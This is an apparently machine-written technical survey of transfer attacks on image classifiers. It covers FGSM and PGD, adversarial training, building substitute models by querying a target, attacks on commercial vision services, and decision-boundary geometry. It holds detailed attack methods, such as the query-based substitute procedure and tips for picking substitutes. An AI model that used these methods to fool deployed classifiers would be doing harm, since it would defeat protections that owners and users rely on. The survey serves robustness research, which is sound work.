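# Transfer of adversarial examples from substitute models to defended and robust models

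## What a transfer attack is and what counts as a defended model

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "traffic light". Someone who can look inside a classifier can usually find a change to the picture, too small for a person to notice, that switches the label. In a transfer attack, the attacker works out the change on a different model, one they can fully inspect, and submits the altered picture to the target classifier without needing to see inside it. This often succeeds, even when the two models have different designs and learned from different pictures. How often it succeeds against a classifier with a defence is harder to establish, partly because researchers use "defended" to mean very different things.

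The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker can inspect the substitute model (also called the surrogate or source model) and wants to fool the target model. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label. Most of the research is on images.

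### Loss, gradient and budget

A modern classifier is a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. For an image x, it computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. Training adjusts θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), which is small when the network gives the correct label y a high probability and large when it does not. An attacker keeps θ fixed and computes the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which has one entry for every colour value in the image. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

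The perturbation budget ε caps the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, that size is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. Moving three values by 8 steps each gives an ℓ∞ size of 8 and an ℓ2 size of about 13.9, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 13.9 could instead change one value by the full 13.9 steps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes that such budgets match real threats poorly. It still uses them because they are precise enough to test, and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

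### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, spends the whole ℓ∞ budget in a single move:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every pixel value goes up or down by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. In an invented example, an image has three grey pixels, (100, 150, 200), and its correct label is "cat". A classifier computes s = 0.02a − 0.03b + 0.01c + 0.9 for pixels a, b and c, and returns "cat" if s is positive and "dog" otherwise. For this image s is 0.4, so the classifier is right. With the usual loss for two classes, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the input gradient is about (−0.008, +0.012, −0.004), so the attack lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second. With ε = 8 the new image is (92, 158, 192), its score is −0.08, and the label becomes "dog". Brightening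 all three pixels by 8 would have left the score at 0.4, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

The invented image lay close to the switching point. Real images may be farther from it, but they have far more pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear score has n inputs and the average size of its weights is m, the sign attack shifts the score by εmn. In the example, that is 8 × 0.02 × 3 = 0.48. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so tiny changes to each value add up to a large shift in the score.

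Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the attack recomputes the gradient at each new point. If a step moves the image outside the budget, the projection Π returns it to the nearest allowed point, which for ℓ∞ means clipping each value separately. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Without the random start, the method is called the basic iterative method or I-FGSM.

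Suppose the random start for the three-pixel image is (93, 155, 196), with a score of 0.07, and α is 3. One step leads to (90, 158, 193). The first pixel is now 10 away from its original 100, so the projection sets it to 92. The result, (92, 158, 193), has a score of −0.07 and gets the label "dog". In this toy classifier the gradient has the same signs everywhere, and further steps would gain little. In a neural network the signs change from place to place, so recomputing them helps. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This isn't proof, because the search could have missed a rare point with a much higher loss.

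### What the attacker can reach

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the target's own parameters and gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also assumes that the attacker knows the training data and the model's design. It says the main reason to assume this much knowledge is to test a system against the worst case.

A query-based attacker sees only what the target returns. In a score-based attack, the target returns a confidence for each class, which the attacker can use to estimate gradients numerically. In a decision-based attack, the target returns only the label, and the attacker searches along the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the label switches. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

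A transfer-only attacker does not query the target model before submitting the finished adversarial example. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, call this the most realistic threat because owners keep parameters secret and can limit the rate of queries, while a transfer attack needs only one submission. This reasoning is fair but incomplete, since the attacker still needs a suitable substitute model, and some attackers train one by querying the target.

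Papers define "black-box" differently. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) benchmark more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and classify transfer as one kind of "black-box" attack, alongside score-based and decision-based attacks. Fenaux and colleagues reserve the term for attacks that use queries. A reader therefore has to check whether a "black-box" attack queries the target thousands of times or not at all.

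White-box results matter even to someone who worries only about transfer, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge of it will also withstand one with less, though the reverse does not follow.

### The first observations of transfer

By 2004, researchers had fooled linear spam filters with altered messages. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to fool neural networks, and one of them noticed transfer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change r to an input x, in the ℓ2 norm, that makes the classifier f give a chosen wrong label l, so f(x + r) = l. They expected the result to depend on accidents of training. To check, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained small networks on each.

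Examples built to fool one network every time also fooled a differently shaped network from the same half 26.2% of the time. Against a network of the original shape trained on the other half, the rate was only 5.9%, not far above the 2.1% of clean digits that this network got wrong anyway. Then the researchers stretched the same changes from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that size caused under 3% errors on every network. So the direction of the change carried over between models that had no training image in common, but an example that only just fools its own model often falls short on another. (Measured transfer therefore depends heavily on the budget.)

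Goodfellow and colleagues also found that models tend to give the same wrong answer. They built adversarial examples on a deep network and tested them on a shallow linear classifier. When both models got the digit wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, which is too often for their errors to be independent.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

An obvious defense against adversarial examples is to train on them. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, generating new examples throughout training and giving them half the weight in the loss. On MNIST, where the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

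Mądry and colleagues gave this adversarial training its general form:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images and their labels, and δ is the change to the image. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the allowed change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum represents the trainer's search for parameters that keep the loss low even under the worst such change. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of images, takes an ordinary training step on the results, and repeats with the updated model. Training on FGSM examples fits the same formula, but roughly approximates the inner maximum with one straight-line step.

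A model with a low loss at the true inner maximum would be safe from every attack within the perturbation budget, including transfer attacks. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so the guarantee depends on how closely an attack approximates it.

### Defended is not the same as robust

The quality of that approximation matters a great deal. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a network on single-step examples from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its accuracy was 77.6% on clean images and 73.9% on single-step examples with a budget of 16/255, but only 1.5% under an iterative attack with the same budget. An undefended network of the same design had an accuracy of 0.7% under the iterative attack.

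That network was a defended model, meaning any model with a defence against adversarial examples, whether or not the defence works. It was not a robust model, meaning one that keeps much of its accuracy under strong white-box attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The model reached 46% accuracy under white-box PGD and 64% under transfer attacks. Robust models still usually lose some accuracy under every attack without collapsing under any, and transfer attacks harm them less than white-box attacks do.

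Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to check that transfer attacks succeed less often than white-box attacks. The opposite pattern suggests gradient masking, in which a defence damages the gradients an attacker needs but leaves misclassified inputs as close to the original as before. The 2014 experiment on MNIST showed this pattern slightly, as the adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of the adversarial examples built on itself and 19.6% of those built on its undefended counterpart.

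Later attacks have broken most published defences. NIST lists three classes that have withstood determined attacks: adversarial training, randomized smoothing (labelling many noisy copies of an image and returning the most common label), and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically. The first two reduce accuracy on clean images, and the third requires a lot of computation.

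Studies of transfer still group working defences with failed ones, and combine quite different mechanisms. The "Defenses" columns in Wang and colleagues' benchmark include an adversarially trained model, a randomized-smoothing model and three systems that clean the image before classifying it. With an ordinary network as the substitute and a budget of 16/255, FGSM succeeds 40.0% of the time against the adversarially trained model and 8.8% against HGD, one of the cleaning systems. GRA, a stronger attack, succeeds 49.7% and 73.6% of the time, respectively. HGD is therefore harder to fool than the adversarially trained model under FGSM but easier under GRA, and an average over the group would describe neither model. Fenaux and colleagues also use the term "defended", but they take their models from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks models by accuracy under strong white-box attack,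 so their results are much more directly relevant to robust models.

### How to count a success

The transfer success rate is the share of examples crafted on the substitute model that the target model misclassifies. Accuracy under attack is the share it classifies correctly, so the two add up to 100% over the same images. Neither measure separates errors caused by the attack from errors the target would have made anyway. Points of accuracy lost, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, corrects for the errors the target makes without an attack.

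The correction can change a conclusion. The table gives averages from Fenaux and colleagues for one attack, VNI-FGSM, on CIFAR-10 with a defended substitute and a budget of 8/255.

| Target models | Wrong on clean images | Wrong under attack | Accuracy under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.98% | 29.82% | 70.18% | 23.84 |
| Defended | 12.28% | 29.47% | 70.53% | 17.19 |

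The attack lowered the undefended models' accuracy by nearly 24 points and the defended models' by about 17, but the two groups look equally vulnerable by success rate or accuracy under attack because the defended models started with twice as many errors. Fenaux and colleagues report the error rate as "accuracy degradation" and put the points lost in brackets, which makes it easy to pick up the wrong number. On ImageNet, they report a "degradation" of 28.14% for an attack called BIA against defended models, but those models had an error rate of 28.34% without any attack, so BIA caused no net loss of accuracy.

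The success rate in Wang and colleagues' benchmark also needs careful interpretation because it counts every wrong label. Switching from I-FGSM to NI-FGSM, a variant with momentum, raises the success rate against VGG-16, an ordinary network, from 36.5% to 66.5%, but against the adversarially trained model only from 39.7% to 40.8%. Because the rate for the adversarially trained model barely changes, it probably consists largely of images the model mislabels without any attack.

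Points lost is the wrong measure for some purposes. Someone choosing a model to deploy under constant attack should care about the accuracy that remains, however it came about. Points lost is also a net figure. If an attack makes ten correct answers wrong and happens to make four wrong answers correct, the measured loss is six answers.

A stricter measure counts success only on images that every model in the comparison labelled correctly when clean. Kurakin and colleagues used a looser filter, keeping the images that the substitute labelled correctly when clean and incorrectly after the attack. With this filter, 13% of the examples from their strongest iterative attack transferred between two copies of the same network with different random starting parameters. The unfiltered error rate for the same attack was 32%. Most of the gap comes from ordinary mistakes, since such a network mislabels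 about 22% of clean images. However, the strict filter leaves only images that are easy for all the models, and the selection changes with the models, so two studies that both apply it may be testing on different images.

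## How an attacker obtains a substitute model, and which ordinary ones work

An attacker without access to the target model's internals can query the target and train a substitute on its outputs, train one on similar data, or download a published one. These methods differ in the resources they need and in how easily the target's owner could notice them. How well the adversarial examples transfer depends on the substitute's design and training, and often has little to do with its accuracy.

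### Training on the target's own answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only the target's labels and knows nothing about its design or training data. Their attack builds the substitute in five steps:

1. Collect a few suitable pictures, such as ten of each handwritten digit.
2. Choose a network design that fits the task.
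3. Ask the target to label every picture in the collection.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on those labels.
5. Make one new picture from each existing one, add the new ones to the collection, and return to step 3.

The fifth step uses the substitute's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each class score changes with each pixel. If O(x) is the label that the target gave to picture x, the attacker takes the row of the Jacobian J for that label and moves every pixel by a fixed step λ:

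x_new = x + λ · sign( J(x)[O(x)] )

If the substitute's "cat" score for the earlier three-pixel picture, (100, 150, 200), rises with the first and third pixels and falls with the second, then λ = 8 gives the new picture (108, 142, 208). The attacker queries the target in the directions where the substitute's output changes fastest, since these should reveal most about where the target's labels switch. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

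The collection doubles each round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. Reversing the sign of λ every few rounds makes the substitute a closer copy. Extending only a random sample of the pictures stops the doubling, so ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They had trained all three models themselves by uploading MNIST digits to the companies' automated services, so none was a product in use. Starting from 150 test digits, they built a substitute whose FGSM examples fooled the MetaMind model 84.24% of the time, though that model mislabelled only about 5% of clean digits. With only 800 queries and a linear substitute, they fooled the Amazon model 96.19% of the time and the Google model 88.94%. However, the perturbation budget was generous, since each pixel could change by 0.3 of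 the brightness range, or about 77/255.

The substitute did not have to be accurate. One that the researchers trained starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad labelled only 67% of test digits correctly, but its adversarial examples fooled the MetaMind model 78.72% of the time. On traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two substitutes with 71%.

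Later work changed how attackers use their queries. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) reports success rates 2 to 3.4 times those of the Jacobian method against one defence, at the same level of distortion. Attackers can also use queries to estimate the target's gradient directly, without a substitute. Bhagoji, He and colleagues did this in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and fooled classifiers hosted by the company Clarifai.

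Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, returned to substitute models and added a mathematical guarantee. Their substitute copies the target only near one image. The attacker draws 10,000 other images, keeps the 299 closest to that image, has the target label them, and trains a small network, ResNet-18, on the labels. The attacker then crafts an adversarial example on this network and submits it to the target. If the target still classifies it correctly, the attacker adds the failed example to the training set with the target's label, shrinks the search region around it, and trains again.

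The guarantee rests on the shrinking region. Suppose the substitute learns each failed example's correct label with a confidence margin m, and its scores change at a rate of at most γ. The search radius starts at δ and shrinks at least by a factor t each round. After k rounds, once

γ · δ · tᵏ ≤ m,

the substitute's label cannot change anywhere within the radius. If the attack on the substitute nevertheless finds a wrong label every time, there is a contradiction, so the target must have given a wrong answer in an earlier round. Chistyakova and Pautov use δ = 0.125 and t = 0.99. With invented values of γ = 10 and m = 0.1, the bound is 252 rounds.

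The guarantee does not extend to a model that is truly robust at the given distance, because the proof assumes that the attack on the substitute succeeds in every round. If the target has no adversarial example in the region, an accurate substitute will eventually have none either, and the attack on it will fail.

On 100 ImageNet pictures, the method always fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 that returned only labels, after 488 queries on average. The average ℓ∞ distance was 0.153, or about 39/255, nearly five times the common budget of 8/255. GeoDA, a decision-based attack that uses no substitute, reached a distance of 0.180 with 525 queries. Chistyakova and Pautov's attacker must repeat these queries for every new picture, whereas the 2016 attacker could reuse one substitute on any number of pictures.

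### Similar data and published models

An attacker who does not query the target, as in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), needs a substitute that already resembles it. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow say in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) that it is often enough for both models to perform the same task. Their training sets can differ, as the 2013 experiment on separate halves of MNIST suggested.

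An attacker can make a substitute by collecting labelled pictures of the kind the target handles and training a classifier on them. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on that classifier. The collection can be small. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked commercial services with substitutes trained on only ten ImageNet classes, with roughly 500 pictures in each. But the attacker must guess the target's task correctly, and a commercial service may use labels that match no public dataset.

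Downloading a model takes even less effort, and most laboratory studies do this. They usually use an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, as in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026). Attackers can also download published robust models, but adversarial examples made on them transfer differently from those made on ordinary models. An attacker without queries cannot try several models against the target and keep the best, so the choice of model matters more than it does for an attacker with queries.

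### Architecture

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet models by using each as the substitute against the other 17, for a total of 306 pairs. From a common set of 1,000 images, they used only those that the substitute labelled correctly when clean. Examples made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred far better than the rest under every attack. Both models are plain stacks of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Examples from most other models transferred well only within their own family, such as from one ResNet to a deeper one.

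The VGG models were among the less accurate of the 18, with about 71% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for the best. Su and colleagues suggest that VGG examples transfer well because later designs all grew out of the same simple convolutional structure. VGG-16 examples also fooled Inception-v2 easily, but Inception-v2 examples were much less effective against VGG-16. The similarity of two models therefore cannot by itself explain transfer, since it is the same in both directions.

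VGG's advantage does not seem to be general. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (Ma, Farahmand and colleagues, 2023) found that ResNet-50 examples fooled VGG-19 43.5% of the time, while VGG-19 examples fooled ResNet-50 30.1% of the time. Against a third design, DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 examples succeeded 50.6% of the time and VGG-19 examples 32.1%. These attacks had a budget of 4/255, while Su and colleagues used iterative attacks with budgets from 0.1 to 0.3 of the brightness range, or about 26/255 to 77/255. The budgets may explain the reversal, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

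Transfer is weaker still between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. In Ma and colleagues' tests, examples made on ResNet-50 fooled a transformer called ViT-B/16 only 18.9% of the time, and examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 19.7% of the time. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports much weaker transfer from the convolutional Inception-v3 to ViT-B/16 than in the other direction, for every attack it compares.

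Design should matter less for query-trained substitutes, because they learn from the target itself. Papernot and colleagues tried nine designs against one digit classifier. Transfer ranged from 43% to 76% with a perturbation budget of 0.4, which leaves some doubt about their conclusion that the choice of design had limited impact. The best design was a copy of the target's, and the largest drop came from removing all convolutional layers.

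### Training length and alignment

An attacker can also change how a given design is trained. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, found that substitutes are much more effective when training stops before they reach their highest accuracy. They saved a copy of each substitute after every epoch (one pass through the training pictures) and used the copies to attack fully trained targets. On CIFAR-10, the most effective copies came from about epochs 20 to 40 of 90.

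With a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, an iterative attack on a fully trained ResNet-18 left a DenseNet-121 target with 21.6% accuracy, while the same attack on the undertrained copy left it with 2.1%. Using the undertrained copy also lowered the accuracy of GoogLeNet, an Inception model, from 35.4% to 5.6%. On ImageNet the gains were usually smaller, and attacks on the small network MobileNetV2 transferred about equally well either way. Miller and Vosoughi saw no benefit from undertraining when the substitute and target were both robust.

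For nearly every attack, the same epoch of the substitute's training worked best against all the targets, so an attacker can find it by testing on other models of their own, without querying the real target. An undertrained network of a different design can also be a stronger substitute than a fully trained network of the target's own design, which evaluations commonly treat as the worst case.

Miller and Vosoughi explain the effect with two measurements. Midway through training, the substitute's gradients pointed in directions more like those of the targets, and its loss surface was less curved, so the attack was less likely to climb a peak that existed only on the substitute. Together with a constant for each design, these measurements accounted for 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy. MobileNetV2 fits the explanation because its curvature did not dip midway through training.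 The researchers cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 30, and gradient similarity jumped soon afterwards, so the best stopping point probably depends on the training schedule.

Ma and colleagues instead adjust a substitute that is already fully trained. In their method, called model alignment, they train the substitute for one more epoch to match the class probabilities of a second, independently trained network, the witness model. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and only the substitute's parameters change. The table gives the transfer success rates for a ResNet-50 substitute under PGD with a budget of 4/255. The tests used only pictures that both the substitute and the target labelled correctly when clean.

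| Witness model | Against DenseNet-121 | Against VGG-19 | Against ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 43.5% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 78.5% | 67.9% | 20.5% |
| Another ResNet-50 | 59.6% | 50.1% | 19.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 55.0% | 47.1% | 19.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 37.8% | 33.4% | 17.7% |

Aligning ResNet-50 with the smallest witness, ResNet-18, helped most. The aligned ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 more often than either original network did, and more often than an attack on both at once. ResNet-18 alone succeeded only 48.6% of the time. Ma and colleagues suggest that a small network has less capacity for idiosyncratic features and relies more on features that other models share. They also found that alignment flattened the loss surface, cutting the size of the input gradient at adversarial examples from 0.453 to 0.171. Undertraining and alignment both seem to help by smoothing the substitute.

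Aligning the convolutional substitute with a transformer made its attacks less effective, even against that same transformer. However, a ViT-B/16 substitute became more effective against every target after alignment with a ResNet-50. Alignment therefore does not reliably improve transfer between convolutional networks and transformers.

### The same network from another random start

Even two networks with the same design and training data will differ, because training starts from random parameters. To measure how much this matters, Katzir and Elovici (*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, 2021) trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting parameters. Two served as substitutes and the other 100 as targets. The researchers used each substitute to build 100 adversarial examples for each of 100 pictures, with matching attack settings, and tried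 every example on every target.

Matching examples from the two substitutes had the same outcome in 80% of untargeted cases and 82% of targeted ones. Much of this agreement came from examples that fooled no target, and without those it fell to 27% and 14%. The drop in the untargeted figure implies that about 73% of untargeted cases were complete failures. That is hard to reconcile with Katzir and Elovici's previous experiment, in which similar examples fooled 36% of such targets on average, so the lower figures may depend heavily on which images they sampled.

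Katzir and Elovici argue that transfer poses little threat wherever failure is costly. Someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for example, gets one attempt and cannot accept even an 80% chance of success, because the other 20% means detection. Transfer success rates are measured over a large batch of examples, but this attacker needs to know whether one particular example will work. Laboratory tests cannot establish that, they argue, because a new random start alone can change the outcome.

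The experiment supports the first part of that argument better than the second. Its examples came from an attack that moves along the substitute's decision boundary, so they only just fooled the substitute, and such examples were already known to transfer poorly. Examples from Miller and Vosoughi's undertrained ResNet-18 reduced accuracy to under 3% on most of its CIFAR-10 targets, and many attackers with only one attempt would accept that chance of failure. Transfer also depends on the picture. Transfer rates varied much less among examples made from one picture (a standard deviation of 0.19) than among all examples (0.45), so an attacker who can choose the picture can look for one that transfers easily.

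Rehearsing an attack on substitute models is less useful when the target may be a different kind of model. On MNIST, Katzir and Elovici tried the same adversarial examples on 100 neural networks and 100 random forests, which classify by the votes of many decision trees. The examples fooled the forests far more often than they fooled the networks, and an example's success against the networks only weakly predicted its success against the forests, with a correlation of 0.24.

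### Commercial vision services

Mao and colleagues tested how well such laboratory findings hold against the 2022 versions of Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They used 180 combinations of substitute model and attack, and made 36,000 adversarial examples for each of two tasks, object recognition and gender classification.

The services return several labels with confidence scores, so Mao and colleagues had to redefine success. They listed by hand which of a service's labels fitted each class. An untargeted attack succeeded if no fitting label stayed above a confidence threshold, and a targeted attack succeeded if a label for the chosen wrong class rose above it. Either can happen without the other, which is why Aliyun's targeted rate in the table exceeds its untargeted one. The table's first two columns are averages over the settings with ResNet substitutes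 on the object task.

| Service | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Untargeted success of selected noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Average rates of 6% to 23% are far below most laboratory figures, and they include any pictures the service would have missed anyway. Targeted attacks did better than in earlier studies, which had reported that they almost never transfer.

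The advice on choosing a substitute held up poorly. No model family, including VGG, had a general advantage. An earlier study had recommended simple substitutes, but VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGG models by about 8 points. Mao and colleagues conclude that medium depth is best, though on the object task a ResNet's depth made no difference to success against the services. Pretraining on all of ImageNet made substitutes about 5% more accurate, but lowered untargeted success by 2 points and raised targeted success by 2. On the gender task, pretraining helped slightly throughout.

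These choices mattered much less than the choice of attack. On the object task, pretraining and changes to the training data explained about 1% of the variation in untargeted success, while the attack algorithm explained 24%. The study did not test deliberate undertraining or alignment, so it doesn't show whether the larger gains from those methods in the laboratory would carry over.

The last column of the table comes from an attack that uses no gradients. Mao and colleagues moved every colour value up or down by 0.1 (about 26/255) at random, and tried up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the substitute. The resulting pictures did better against every service than the average attack. The comparison favours this attack, because some of the others make far smaller changes. Noise this strong may also succeed by pushing the right label's score below the threshold, in which case the substitute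 contributes very little.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* cautions that the usual untargeted laboratory test at 16/255 may overestimate transfer, partly because the distortion is so large, and adds targeted tests at 16/255 and 4/255.

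## How close the decision boundaries of different models lie

Larger perturbations tend to transfer better because the substitute and the target each have a decision boundary near the image, and the two rarely coincide exactly. An adversarial example has to go far enough past the substitute's boundary to cross the target's too, and that distance depends on the gap between the two boundaries.

### Measuring the gap

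Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, defined two distances for this. Start from a picture x and move in a straight line in direction d. The minimum distance is how far one can go before model f changes its label:

MinDist(f, x) = the smallest ε > 0 for which f(x + ε·d) ≠ f(x)

The inter-boundary distance is the difference between two models' minimum distances along the same line:

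InterDist(f₁, f₂, x) = | MinDist(f₁, x) − MinDist(f₂, x) |

Suppose the substitute's label switches after 2 units and the target's after 2.5. The gap is 0.5, so a change of length 2.2 fools only the substitute and a change of length 3 fools both. If the target's label switched after 1.5 units instead, the gap would still be 0.5, but the target would be fooled before the substitute. Adding the gap to the substitute's minimum distance therefore gives a length that is enough to fool both models in either case.

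Tramèr and colleagues compared three kinds of MNIST classifier: logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. They measured ℓ2 distances from each digit in three directions: toward an adversarial example, toward the nearest test digit of another class, and toward a random image that the model put in another class. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to the boundary in all three directions. Logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units away toward the nearest digit of another class, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 unit from it. The results were similar on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for training malware detectors. However, the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger when the support vector machine served as the substitute, probably because it handled the ten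 classes as ten separate yes-or-no problems.

For two undefended neural networks, the average minimum distance from a digit to the substitute's decision boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the average gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. A change of length 1.96 should therefore be enough to cross both boundaries for a typical digit. The attack used a length of 5, which overshoots the substitute's boundary by 3.36, more than ten times the gap. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, a length of 5 changes each pixel by about 46/255.

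If overshooting explains transfer, attacks that look for the smallest possible change should transfer poorly, and one such attack did. It searches only the small region around a digit where the network is exactly linear. It found an adversarial example for 93% of digits, but only 17% of these transferred to a second network, compared with 95% for a one-step gradient attack. In Katzir and Elovici's experiments, examples close to the decision boundary also transferred poorly.

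### Early adversarial training barely moved the boundary

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the measurement with an adversarially trained network as the target. The average gap in the adversarial direction rose from 0.32 to 0.63. A perturbation of length 2.27 was now enough for a typical digit, less than half the length of 5 that the attack used. They concluded that the defence had left the boundary in roughly the same place and had mainly damaged the gradients that a white-box attacker would follow.

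The outcome depends on the perturbation budget. A perturbation of length 2.1 would exceed the average threshold for the undefended target (1.96) but not for the defended one (2.27), so the same defence would look useful.

The figure of 0.63 applies to the early, single-step form of adversarial training, not the later iterative form, so it is not evidence that the boundaries of today's robust models lie close to those of ordinary models.

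### How many directions lead across

An attacker doesn't have to follow the gradient exactly. If many different directions lead from an image to a wrong answer on one model, some of them are more likely to do so on another. Tramèr and colleagues therefore counted how many mutually perpendicular directions lead across the decision boundary, and called this number the dimension of the adversarial subspace.

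The count has a simple upper limit. Let g be the input gradient, and suppose that the loss must rise by γ before the label switches. A small change r raises the loss by about g·r. Each change may have a length of at most ε and must achieve g·r ≥ γ, so the cosine of its angle with the gradient must be at least

α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between a vector and any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. If there are k directions and each has a cosine of at least α, then kα² ≤ 1. An attacker can reach this limit by choosing k directions that all make the same angle with the gradient, so that each cosine is 1/√k. With d input values in total, the largest possible number is

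k = min( ⌊1/α²⌋, d )

(The paper's main text prints the ratio α upside down, and its next sentence says that k grows with γ. The lemma and its proof are correct: k grows with the budget and the steepness of the loss, and shrinks as γ grows.)

If the loss were linear, α would be the distance to the boundary along the gradient divided by the budget. A boundary at half the budget gives α = 1/2 and four orthogonal directions, while one at a tenth of the budget gives 100 directions. Doubling the budget quadruples the count, which is another reason transfer depends so heavily on the budget.

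Tramèr and colleagues built these directions for pairs of MNIST networks, with a length of 5, and tested each one on both networks.

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions that fool the substitute | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, directions that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures that fool the substitute | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

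Fifty-six percent of the directions transferred between fully connected networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, but only 15% transferred between convolutional networks, which are much closer to the image classifiers people use. The often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from the fully connected pair. The random mixtures transferred better than the single directions, most likely because each direction is partly aligned with the gradient and a mixture is more closely aligned with it than any one of them.

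The count of 44 is also higher than the formula predicts. An average minimum distance of 1.64 and a budget of 5 give α ≈ 0.33 and only nine directions. Part of the difference comes from averaging, since squaring gives great weight to the most vulnerable digits, some of which had over 200 directions. The loss is also not really linear over such long distances.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found a further problem. Tramèr's team clipped every altered digit to keep its pixel values between black and white. Clipping changes the direction of a perturbation, which matters a great deal on MNIST because over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are already fully black or fully white. When Paiton's team repeated the procedure on 100 digits, no pair of clipped directions was still at a right angle. They conclude that the published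 dimensions are based on poorly defined subspaces.

The objection means that the 44 directions partly repeat one another, but it does not show that the true number is small, because directions can be independent without being perpendicular. Paiton and colleagues then ran a search that kept the directions perpendicular and the pixels within the allowed range. They found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, they found 50 directions, the maximum they had set, for every one of 100 pictures. So the broader claim that a picture has many separate directions that lead to a wrong answer holds up well on photographs.

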